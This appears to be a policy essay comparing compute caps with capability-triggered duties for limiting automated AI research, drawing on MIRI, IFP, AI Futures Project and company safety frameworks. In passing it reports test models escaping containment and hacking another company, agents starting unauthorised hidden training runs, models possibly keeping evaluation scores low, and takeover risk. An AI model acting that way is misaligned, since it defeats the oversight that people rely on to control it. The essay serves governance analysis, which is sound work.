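# Combining Compute Caps with Capability-Triggered Obligations on Automated AI Research

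## What a compute cap and a capability trigger each limit

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop AI, which includes writing code, designing and running experiments, and choosing what to try next. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, divides the abilities this work requires into software engineering and "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Full automation would require both. If each generation of AI systems then built its successor faster than people could, that would be what Fortune (2026) and most people in the field call recursive self-improvement.

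An agreement could limit automated AI research with a compute cap, a capability trigger, or both. A compute cap is a fixed upper limit on computing power. A capability trigger is a measured level of AI research ability at which stated duties begin to apply. People who agree that automated research needs a limit disagree about which to use.

### Why limits are under debate

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their employers believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone can understand or control them, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".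 An early copy of the letter has 1,171 names and a later copy has 1,386. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, both signed. Their companies told CNN that they welcomed the idea (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). A week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped their test environment and hacked another company.

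In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In the autumn METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied Anthropic from the inside. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's estimate that capabilities there have advanced at about twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI research by AI systems probably accounts for most of the gain. Anthropic redacted some of the findings behind the estimate, so outsiders cannot fully check it. Before METR's study came out, IFP noted that independent benchmarks from the research institute Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August. The findings differ partly because METR counted unreleased models, which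 public benchmarks miss.

The signatories asked for the ability to slow automated AI research but did not ask anyone to slow it yet, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. Their personal comments show little other agreement. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will stay limited in scope. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because he would rather have a plan than panic. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, says in *Pacing the Frontier* that pacing works only if it is international and that a bad version could make things worse. Leo Gao of OpenAI wants the whole race to go slower,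 an aim that suits a compute cap, whereas Jasjeet Sekhon of Google DeepMind writes of pacing "the riskiest capabilities", which suits a capability trigger.

By the end of the year, the two most prominent signatories had stated their own positions. Pachocki proposed that companies agree on common limits and keep to them until researchers can better understand and monitor AI behaviour, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) quotes and rejects that passage in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and wants research paused as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what "pacing" means or how it would work. The complaint is fair, because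 pacing anything requires someone to choose a quantity and limit it.

### What computing power does in AI research

FLOP counts the arithmetic operations that a computation uses, and FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware performs them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, Institute for Law & AI, 2025) compares FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. People write these large numbers as powers of ten, such as 10²⁶ FLOP.

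Training produces a model by adjusting its internal values over large amounts of data. Inference is running a trained model, whether for a paying customer or inside the company. Research experiments are often small training runs that test a new design or data mixture before a developer uses it in a large run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) counts four things as compute for capabilities research: experiments to improve algorithms and data, the generation and filtering of data, the training of more capable models, and any internal inference that serves these ends. Running an AI agent to write code for the next model falls under internal inference and does not itself train anything.

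### Four kinds of compute cap

Suppose a developer's research over a year consists of large training runs that use T₁, T₂ and so on, experiments that use E in total, data generation that uses G, and inference by research agents that uses N. Let H be everything the developer's chips do in that year, customers included. Four different caps are then possible:

- per run: each Tᵢ ≤ X, and likewise each single experiment
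- per cluster: the FLOP/s of each connected group of chips ≤ R
- total research budget: T₁ + T₂ + … + E + G + N ≤ B
- share of the developer's compute: (T₁ + T₂ + … + E + G + N) / H ≤ s

The per-run cap is the most familiar, but it limits automated research the least, because it does not include N or bound the sum E. A hypothetical developer whose chips sustain 10²⁰ FLOP/s performs about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP per run, it could not train any model for longer than about twelve days on the whole fleet. In a year, it could still carry out about thirty runs at the limit, or thirty thousand experiments of 10²³ FLOP each, or use all of its compute for research agents. The cap covers even less under the usual definition of "training compute", which Pistillo and colleagues note normally includes only the final pre-training run, not test runs or later fine-tuning. The EU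 AI Act has a broader definition that includes synthetic data and fine-tuning, but it also counts compute per model.

A per-cluster cap slows large training runs without forbidding them. A cluster capped at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would need a little over three years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Agents and small experiments need fewer connected chips, so a developer with a hundred permitted clusters can run them on all hundred at once. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cluster limit for a different purpose, to force large groups of chips into monitored facilities.

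Only the budget and share caps limit the agents. As a developer buys more chips, the compute allowed under a share cap grows, while a budget stays fixed. Larsen and Dean propose capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute. In their made-up example of a disclosure, such research takes 64%, so the cap would cut the company's research compute by about three-quarters. Once its fleet had grown a little more than fourfold, though, its research would have as much compute as before.

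Both of these caps also require someone to decide which jobs count as research. Larsen and Dean admit that a crisp definition is hard and that there are many edge cases. A per-run or per-cluster cap mostly avoids this problem, because an inspector only has to count operations or chips.

### What a capability trigger limits

A capability trigger limits none of these quantities directly. Below the trigger, a developer may use all the computing power it can buy. Once measured research ability reaches the trigger, an if-then obligation applies. The obligation may be as light as a report to a government body, or it may be an outside audit, stronger security against theft, or a halt. IFP proposes conditional rules under which developers that cross a threshold would move computing power and staff away from the riskiest automated research, either into wider use of existing AI or into making further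 automation safer. Rodriguez (2026), in a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares such checkpoints to the inspection of a skyscraper. Nobody makes the builder work at half speed, but if the engineers find a crack, building stops until it is fixed.

A trigger can attach to the model a company is building or to the model that does the research. It also needs a metric, which affects how the trigger works. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pistillo and colleagues class this kind of measure as technical performance, which improves smoothly with training compute. They distinguish it from capability, the ability to complete real tasks, which sometimes jumps. A perplexity limit would therefore behave partly like a compute cap, but it would still hold if better algorithms let a developer reach the same perplexity with less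 compute. However, a perplexity score may not indicate much about research ability.

### Counting before, measuring after

The two limits differ mainly in timing. Developers plan a training run in detail, so they know roughly how many FLOP it will take before they start, and a regulator can refuse permission before the model exists. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that compute is technically feasible to measure and that few companies hold large amounts of it. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that evaluators can at present determine capability reliably only after the fact. By then the developer has spent its money and, as Rodriguez observes, the model exists and thieves can steal it. Evaluators also find it much easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one.

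A regulator can count compute in advance, but compute is only a proxy for capability. Pistillo and colleagues review research estimating that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, after three years under an unchanged cap, a developer could train a model that would have taken sixteen times the permitted compute at the start. Fine-tuning and other improvements after training can add the equivalent of another five- to thirtyfold increase in training compute. Some people would instead set the cap in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data since a reference date. There is no agreed way to calculate effective compute, and any method would require choosing a measure of performance first, which brings back part of the measurement problem that the cap was supposed to avoid.

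The timing advantage also applies mainly to caps on runs and clusters, because an auditor can check a cap on a research budget or share only job by job, as the year's work goes on.

### Four ways to combine them

A layered regime, one that applies a cap and a trigger to the same developers at the same time, can take several forms.

One way to combine the two is to set the compute cap as a ceiling above the capability triggers. A developer takes on heavier duties as capability rises, and must stop at a set amount of compute regardless of its test results. Pistillo and colleagues describe proposals with such a ceiling above lower tiers, though those tiers are also mostly defined by compute, and some of the proposals allow exceptions, for instance for a multinational safety consortium. The ceiling is a backstop that matters only if the finer limits below it have failed or someone has gamed them.

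Compute can also serve as a filter that decides who faces evaluation. Pistillo and colleagues recommend this use, arguing that a compute threshold should lead to further scrutiny and should not be "an end in and of itself". The filter costs little to apply and spares small companies and universities, which cannot afford large runs. The choice of threshold depends on workload as well as danger. When they wrote, more than 200 models exceeded 10²³ FLOP, so a threshold that low would have burdened regulators and developers for little gain. The EU set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, set one at 10²⁶. Because a model below the threshold can still be dangerous, EU law allows the European Commission to designate such a model based on its capabilities or impact.

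A third arrangement is to adjust the cap according to measured capability. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* setting minimum shares of compute for serving customers and for published safety research, which together cap the compute left for everything else. Government evaluators would watch how fast capabilities were rising and adjust the shares. Because no single score would trigger a halt, a measurement error would make the cap somewhat too tight or too loose, which is a milder failure than a missed trigger.

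Finally, either limit may be enough to halt work. A developer stops when its compute reaches X or its measured capability reaches Y, whichever comes first. It must therefore stay below both limits to keep working, whereas under a filter it can avoid the heavier duties by staying below just one, because those duties require both a large model and a worrying test result. The either-or rule causes more false alarms, since a mistake in either measurement can stop harmless work. The EU's power of designation also has this either-or form, but it determines who takes on duties and does not halt anyone.

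### The three positions

Scher and colleagues, among others, favor a compute cap. They argue that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, so the safe course is a low limit that inspectors can check, with bans on some research to keep better algorithms from undoing it. Others, whose view is close to IFP's, would begin restrictions only when automated research reaches a level that careful analysis has shown to be dangerous. A third group, which includes the AI Futures Project, would use compute limits to slow progress and set how tight those limits are based on measured capability.

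They disagree on five points. The first is how much progress automated researchers could make under a fixed compute cap, since part of their work would be improving algorithms. The second is whether anyone can measure research ability well enough to base a legal duty on the result, when a model or its developer may have reason to keep the score low. The third is whether two limits are harder to evade than one, since a single weakness, such as a hidden data centre, might defeat both. The fourth is whether the extra protection from a second limit is worth the cost and intrusion of more inspections. The fifth is which limit should prevail when a small training run produces a very capable researcher, or an enormous one produces a model that appears harmless in tests.

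## The view that a compute cap should govern

The most detailed plan for a compute cap is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) again calls catastrophe the most likely outcome.

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that stops AI capabilities from advancing, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. The halt would begin before anyone creates a system that can automate AI research, because such a system might produce superhuman AI within months or a few years. The draft sets no level of research ability that triggers obligations, since its purpose is to prevent anyone from building automated researchers.

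### What the draft allows and forbids

The rules depend on how many FLOP a training run uses:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft prohibits the run.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must declare the run in advance, obtain approval and accept monitoring.
- Below 10²² FLOP, nobody needs permission.
- Further training of a finished model may not exceed 10²³ FLOP.

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit. A training run at the limit costs around a million dollars.

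The rule on further training is mainly for models that predate the agreement. People could keep using these models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Governments cannot recall downloaded copies, but Scher and colleagues think governments can stop people from making large changes to them.

The draft defines a training run to include fine-tuning, learning by trial and error, and large searches that update a model's parameters. Like any per-run cap, its cap leaves small experiments unrestricted, so the draft relies on a separate research ban to limit them.

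A developer who wants to train in the middle band must give the coalition's technical body all its training code, supervised access to its data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must both approve in writing. The technical body may ask for copies of the model during training, and may order a pause if it finds worrying abilities or behaviour. Even this plan has a kind of capability trigger, though it depends on the inspectors' judgement rather than a set score.

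All the thresholds can change. The head of the technical body may change them immediately when delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto. Scher and colleagues see the need for consensus as protection against pressure to relax the rules, but it also makes them hard to tighten. If 10²⁴ FLOP turned out to be dangerous and the limit were cut in an emergency, either country could use its veto to bring the old limit back after thirty days.

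### Why not limit capability directly?

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability. They settle for compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do, and a dangerous model already exists by the time anyone can test it.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why scaling laws, the best-known forecasting method, do not solve this. Scaling laws let a company estimate from small experiments how well a much larger model will predict text. As with a perplexity limit, a regulator would still face the notoriously hard task of connecting that measure to real abilities such as doing AI research. Scaling laws also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, but both are improving quickly.

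Testing after training has another drawback. If a finished model can do harm just by running, inspectors must control inference as well as training. Scher and colleagues make this argument about models that can do much of the work of AI development, which could find more efficient algorithms that make up for limits on hardware. They think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that an existing one is not doing forbidden research.

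This is a good argument for acting early, but it has become harder to use. In August 2025 the authors judged that it was not obvious that running existing models could do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. OpenAI's automated research intern and METR's findings at Anthropic have since made that judgement doubtful. The draft would let companies keep running the models they already have. Its research ban would still apply to the use of those models, but it would have to be enforced largely through interviews with researchers and checks on where they work, which are methods for monitoring people. The authors warn that monitoring inference could become impossible if capabilities advance too far before an agreement begins. A government that adopted the draft now would probably need to add stricter controls on inference.

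### Why the cap needs a ban on research

AI systems improve because developers use more compute and find better algorithms. Scher and colleagues argue that limiting only one of these would let progress continue through the other. With chip controls alone, researchers would keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, by about a factor of three each year if past trends continued. Developers could still train much larger models with existing methods if only research were restricted.

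Besides average trends, a single discovery could also undermine a cap with little warning. According to one estimate cited in the paper, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress in one step. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little compute that the cap would never apply to it.

The draft therefore restricts research into:

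- better training methods for general-purpose AI
- ways to train across many small sites or otherwise escape the thresholds
- the manufacture of AI chips
- the design of faster or more efficient chips

The technical body would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, could continue as long as it did not advance general abilities.

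Scher and colleagues think such a ban is enforceable partly because few people can do the work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Officials would interview these researchers, place auditors in high-risk organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people developing an alternative kind of AI on ordinary hardware would be much harder to find.

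#### The algorithm check

Inspections of runs monitored under the cap also help enforce the research ban. The technical body keeps a list of approved training techniques, and inspectors check the code of every run above 10²² FLOP against it. MIRI says the list would include algorithms from before the agreement. A newer algorithm would be evidence that someone had broken the ban.

A company that secretly discovers a training method five times more efficient could not use it in a declared run without showing it to American and Chinese inspectors. It could still use the method in runs below 10²² FLOP, which nobody checks, or on hidden chips. MIRI admits that the plan relies on a gamble that illicit research will never make 10²² FLOP enough to build superintelligence.

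This check is central to the case for a cap. If the ban holds, 10²⁴ FLOP will produce roughly the same capability in five years as on the first day, and a regulator can enforce the limit without a reliable test of what a model can do. MIRI adds that scaling laws might start to give solid predictions once algorithms and data had stopped improving.

#### What evaluations are still for

Because the ban may fail, Scher and colleagues keep evaluations in the plan. The technical body may test any model from a declared run to learn how much capability a given amount of compute produces, and may then propose changes to the thresholds or the list of restricted research.

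If a model trained with 5 × 10²² FLOP, using only approved techniques, performed as well as older models trained with ten times as much compute, inspectors would have to find out where the gain came from. The developer might have hidden some research or found much better data. Evaluators would also repeat tests on old models, since a new way of prompting can make one perform far better with no further training. They could examine training data for signs that a developer is preparing a model to automate AI research.

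An inaccurate capability evaluation does less damage under a compute cap than under a capability trigger. If a model scores below its true ability, the technical body may notice progress late, but the cap still prohibits the developer from training beyond 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Sixteen chips for two years

The draft requires any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. The limit should also make it impractical to reach 10²⁴ FLOP on unmonitored chips, which Scher and colleagues calculate would take about 730 days.

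Their figure assumes that the chips work with 8-bit numbers and reach 50 percent utilisation, meaning half of their theoretical top speed. At that rate one H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so:

- 16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s
- 10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 730 days

The paper calls these settings "realistic but optimistic". At 40 percent utilisation instead of 50, the run would take about 913 days rather than 730. If it also used 16-bit numbers, which halve the chip's top speed, it would take about five years. The published figure is cautious because a less efficient cheater would need longer.

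The same arithmetic gives these times for other clusters, again with 8-bit numbers:

| H100 chips | 10²³ FLOP at 50% | 10²³ FLOP at 40% | 10²⁴ FLOP at 50% | 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 73 days | 91 days | 730 days | 913 days |
| 100 | 12 days | 15 days | 117 days | 146 days |
| 1,000 | 28 hours | 35 hours | 12 days | 15 days |
| 100,000 | 17 minutes | 21 minutes | 2.8 hours | 3.5 hours |

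The 16-chip limit protects the cap on new models much better than it protects the cap on further training. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could train a powerful older model further and pass 10²³ FLOP in about three months, even at 40 percent utilisation.

A hundred hidden chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under five months, and they would be hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a facility of that size fits inside a 12-metre container and has cooling equipment like an ordinary commercial building's. Satellites reliably detect data centres only if they hold about 10,000 H100s or more. MIRI accepts that its own 16-chip limit "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

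The largest clusters pose a different problem, because a government that expelled the inspectors could use a declared data centre of 100,000 chips to break the cap in an afternoon. Scher and colleagues estimate that destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them would increase the time needed to a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so that people could continue using current AI, and they rely on other states being willing to intervene, by force as a last resort.

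### How other proposals set the number

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. Four specify thresholds: the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025), and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), which also sorts AI systems into risk tiers.

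| Proposal | Training prohibited above (FLOP) | Training licensed or monitored above (FLOP) | Processing speed prohibited above (FLOP/s) | Processing speed licensed or monitored above (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴; further training 10²³ | 10²² | none | 16 H100s (about 1.6 × 10¹⁶) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | none | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵; also changes that make an existing model more capable | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁷ |
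| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ |

The highest proposed caps on training are a thousand times the lowest. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The MIRI draft would prohibit a new run of that size based on training compute alone, while Miotti and Aguirre would not even require a licence on that basis.

A high cap is easier to enforce. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 10,000 H100s more than three years at the draft's assumed speed, and a cluster that large is usually visible from space. A low cap allows only less capable models, but inspectors must then search for clusters that may be undetectable. MIRI recognises this trade-off but gives little weight to ease of monitoring because it worries more about permitting a dangerous model.

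### What the cap would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of their plan. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Inspections might expose secrets, and governments could misuse their new powers over data centres and researchers. The draft would also prohibit harmless models. MIRI does not think today's frontier models are dangerous in the relevant sense, but it would still ban training more like them.

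Their main reply is that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is far above the risks that governments accept elsewhere, for example in nuclear power. They add that people could keep using existing models, and that the technical body could exempt safe work such as medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. As for authoritarianism, they think the present course is worse, since it might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. How convincing this is depends on whether one shares their estimate of the danger and believes the agreement would remove much of it. They admit they cannot predict how well enforcement would work.

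Another drawback is the loss of automated safety research. Some people would accept a short pause and then have AI systems work out how to keep AI under control. Scher and colleagues grant that this might work if developers were far more cautious than they are now. They still call it an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may be too dangerous to use.

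### A number nobody can justify

MIRI says that nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. Scher and colleagues describe their thresholds as guesses that need further study. This leaves open why a treaty should use 10²⁴ FLOP rather than some other number.

MIRI answers that a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead should brake, even with almost no idea how far away it is. Scher and colleagues also point out that treaties often use numerical limits because such limits prevent arguments over vague wording. A 1974 treaty limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set its limits so far below existing fleets that the naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships.

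The fog comparison supports a low cap, but it would support 10²³ or 10²² FLOP just as well. A better argument for 10²⁴ is that people have already used models from larger training runs without a catastrophe. This experience suggests that runs of that size are safe with the algorithms of 2025, so the cap does not depend entirely on a forecast.

The gap between the cap and the frontier also allows for delay. MIRI expected the agreement to take effect one to two years after publication. If better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then match a late-2025 run of 3 × 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the scale of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. MIRI suspects recent progress has been much faster. Nearly a year has passed without an agreement, so negotiators who started from this draft today would have reason to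 choose a lower cap.

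## The view that measured capability should govern

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would prohibit new models of a kind that MIRI itself does not consider dangerous. People who prefer to tie duties to measured capability, or to an assessment of risk, think this is too great a restriction to impose in advance. They would impose duties on developers only once some part of the research became dangerous.

One of their reasons is that compute is a loose guide to progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who thinks that much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently rather than from using more of it. Illustrative figures in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, help show what a cap could miss. Suppose that in an ordinary year compute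 grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so that effective compute grows ninefold. If a cap froze compute, the threefold gain from algorithms would remain. If automated researchers then improved algorithms at twice the usual rate, efficiency alone would grow ninefold in a year (3 × 3), and effective compute would grow as fast as in an ordinary year without the cap. Whether research can speed up that much without more compute is disputed. MIRI would ban the research too, which would mean policing what thousands of people work on.

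A compute cap also limits work that nobody fears. A FLOP used to predict protein shapes counts the same as one used for an automated researcher, unless officials grant an exemption.

The best argument for a trigger, I think most of its supporters would agree, concerns people who disagree about the future.

 

Fist, Khan and colleagues make this argument in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026), the report that sets out IFP's conditional plan. They cite a simple METR model in which AI systems do over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032, but they also think full automation might only keep progress on its present trend, for instance because compute runs short or extra research effort brings diminishing returns. A cap restricts a sceptic now because of a danger he doubts, whereas a conditional rule restricts him only if he turns out to be wrong, so he and a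 worried colleague can support the same rule without first settling their disagreement. The rule works only if somebody notices in time that the threshold has been reached.

### The Institute for Progress design

Fist and colleagues want the government to first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, then set thresholds after careful analysis. A threshold might concern the speed of progress or the pursuit of particular capabilities. Once a developer crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move chips and researchers into serving customers or building specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. The developer could also use those resources to make its models safer or to strengthen society's defences against what the models can do.

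No chips would have to sit idle, and AI could still improve much faster than it does today. Fist and colleagues use Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which brought a marked jump in hacking ability, as their measure of a large step. They want to prevent AI from advancing by a step of that size every day.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would write the guidelines. These would cover the thresholds, how closely people must oversee automated research, how developers should monitor their agents, and how a company could shift its resources and stay in business. Fist and colleagues mainly want government and industry to have a plan before they need one. They do not claim that automation already justifies such measures or ask anyone to commit to a particular set.

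They apply five tests to any policy adopted in the near term. It should:

- address only serious and irreversible harms
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- cost little, or bring other benefits, if the danger never appears
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse

MIRI's draft fails at least the third test, since its costs would be large if the danger proved unreal.

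IFP's design sets no threshold. MIRI's number is a guess, but a developer can at least tell whether it has exceeded that number. Even if IFP's design had thresholds, crossing one would only "trigger consideration" of moving resources, so officials would still have to make the hard decision afterwards, when capabilities might be rising fast. Fist and colleagues ask how long policymakers would have if progress stays exponential, but do not answer.

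Officials would also need good data, such as the share of research tasks that a company delegates to AI, how often people step in, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish these figures voluntarily and advise against a legal duty to do so, although they would place CAISI staff inside the companies. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would create a very light legal duty triggered by capability. It would require a report on any internal model that shows, unprompted, that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research.

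### What the companies have promised

The leading developers already have triggers for AI research in their own safety policies. The table lists those in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (in force since July 2026), version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Company and level | Threshold | What the company says it will do |
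|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Log and analyse all critical development work, pursue ambitious security projects, test models for bad tendencies, publish externally reviewed risk reports |
| OpenAI, High | A model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Put sufficient safeguards in place before deployment |
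| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | Put safeguards in place during development, and halt until it has specified adequate ones |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Strengthen security against theft of the model |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | Strengthen security further, and review the safety case before large-scale internal use |

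Anthropic defines a doubling as two years' progress in one, so a baseline of ninefold annual growth in effective compute would have to become 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because progress does not rise in proportion to effort. The baseline is the fastest progress Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI.

METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has about doubled is almost exactly at this threshold, though its uncertainty range extends to both sides. Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed it. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the research threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

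OpenAI also judges for itself whether its models have crossed its threshold for self-improvement. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and hacking risks but not for self-improvement. The paper also criticises OpenAI for not defining a "superhuman" research scientist or the safeguards that would be adequate at the Critical level. Those definitions determine when a halt begins and ends.

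Triggers can still affect what a company does. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a coming model. It did not wait for proof, which is sensible when evaluators can show that an ability exists more easily than that it is absent. Later that month, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited this finding and the July hack as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout training. However, hacking ability is easier to test than research ability. A company can also restrict dangerous hacking features and still sell the rest of the model, whereas halting automated research would set it back much more.

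#### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The revision of 24 February 2026 removed that unconditional pledge. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that many people had relied on for important decisions.

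Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. At the research threshold, the recommendations include security against the most capable states and controls that would stop even the chief executive from misusing the models. Anthropic will not commit to these measures unilaterally, though it has made some commitments that depend on competitors doing the same. It also remains free to pause.

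This is strong evidence against relying on voluntary triggers, since Anthropic dropped the promise before it ever had to keep it. It is weaker evidence against triggers in law, because a company that had promised to cap its own compute would have faced the same pressure from its rivals, and Anthropic's reasoning supports binding everyone at once. Triggers do have an extra weakness, because their wording leaves more room for revision than a compute cap's does. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and one of them clarified what counts as a doubling of progress.

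#### Duties short of a halt

A trigger can carry duties that a company would find easier to accept. Clymer and colleagues proposed four in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), to apply once AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development:

- Developers should understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even after automating that work.
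- They should be able to detect internal agents that seriously misuse compute, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.
- They should promptly tell their home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that arises from accelerated research.
- They should secure their critical software against theft by people or AI systems if rapid self-improvement to catastrophic capabilities becomes possible.

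None of these duties limits the speed of research. They are useful mainly because a mistaken trigger would do little damage. A developer that adopted all four too early would have better records and security. Adopting them too late would do more harm, particularly with the second duty, because an agent that has already started a hidden training run may be hard to stop.

### A limit on risk

Research ability is itself only a proxy for risk, because a very capable model under good control may be safer than a weaker one that nobody watches. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests, alongside its simpler options, that governments limit risk directly, for example by requiring a company to keep the existential risk from its operations below 1 percent a month.

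Several outside assessors would get the same access as employees and estimate the risk for a coming period. They would have to estimate it in advance because nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe afterwards. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates, with the same weights for every company.

The 1 percent comes from an example. Suppose that going from AI that can do all coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything would take 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Suppose also that regulation could lower this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each run a risk of 1 percent a month, and the risks are independent, the total is close to that target:

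- 3 companies × 18 months = 54 company-months
- 1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 0.42, or 42 percent

A monthly limit does not fix the total, though. If regulation stretched the same transition to 30 months and every company stayed at its limit, the total would be about 60 percent. A regulator would have to lower the monthly figure for a longer transition or set a budget for the whole transition. The AI Futures Project concedes that even 1 percent is enormous compared with the one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour that American aviation rules allow. It also thinks that companies might find 1 percent extremely hard to achieve.

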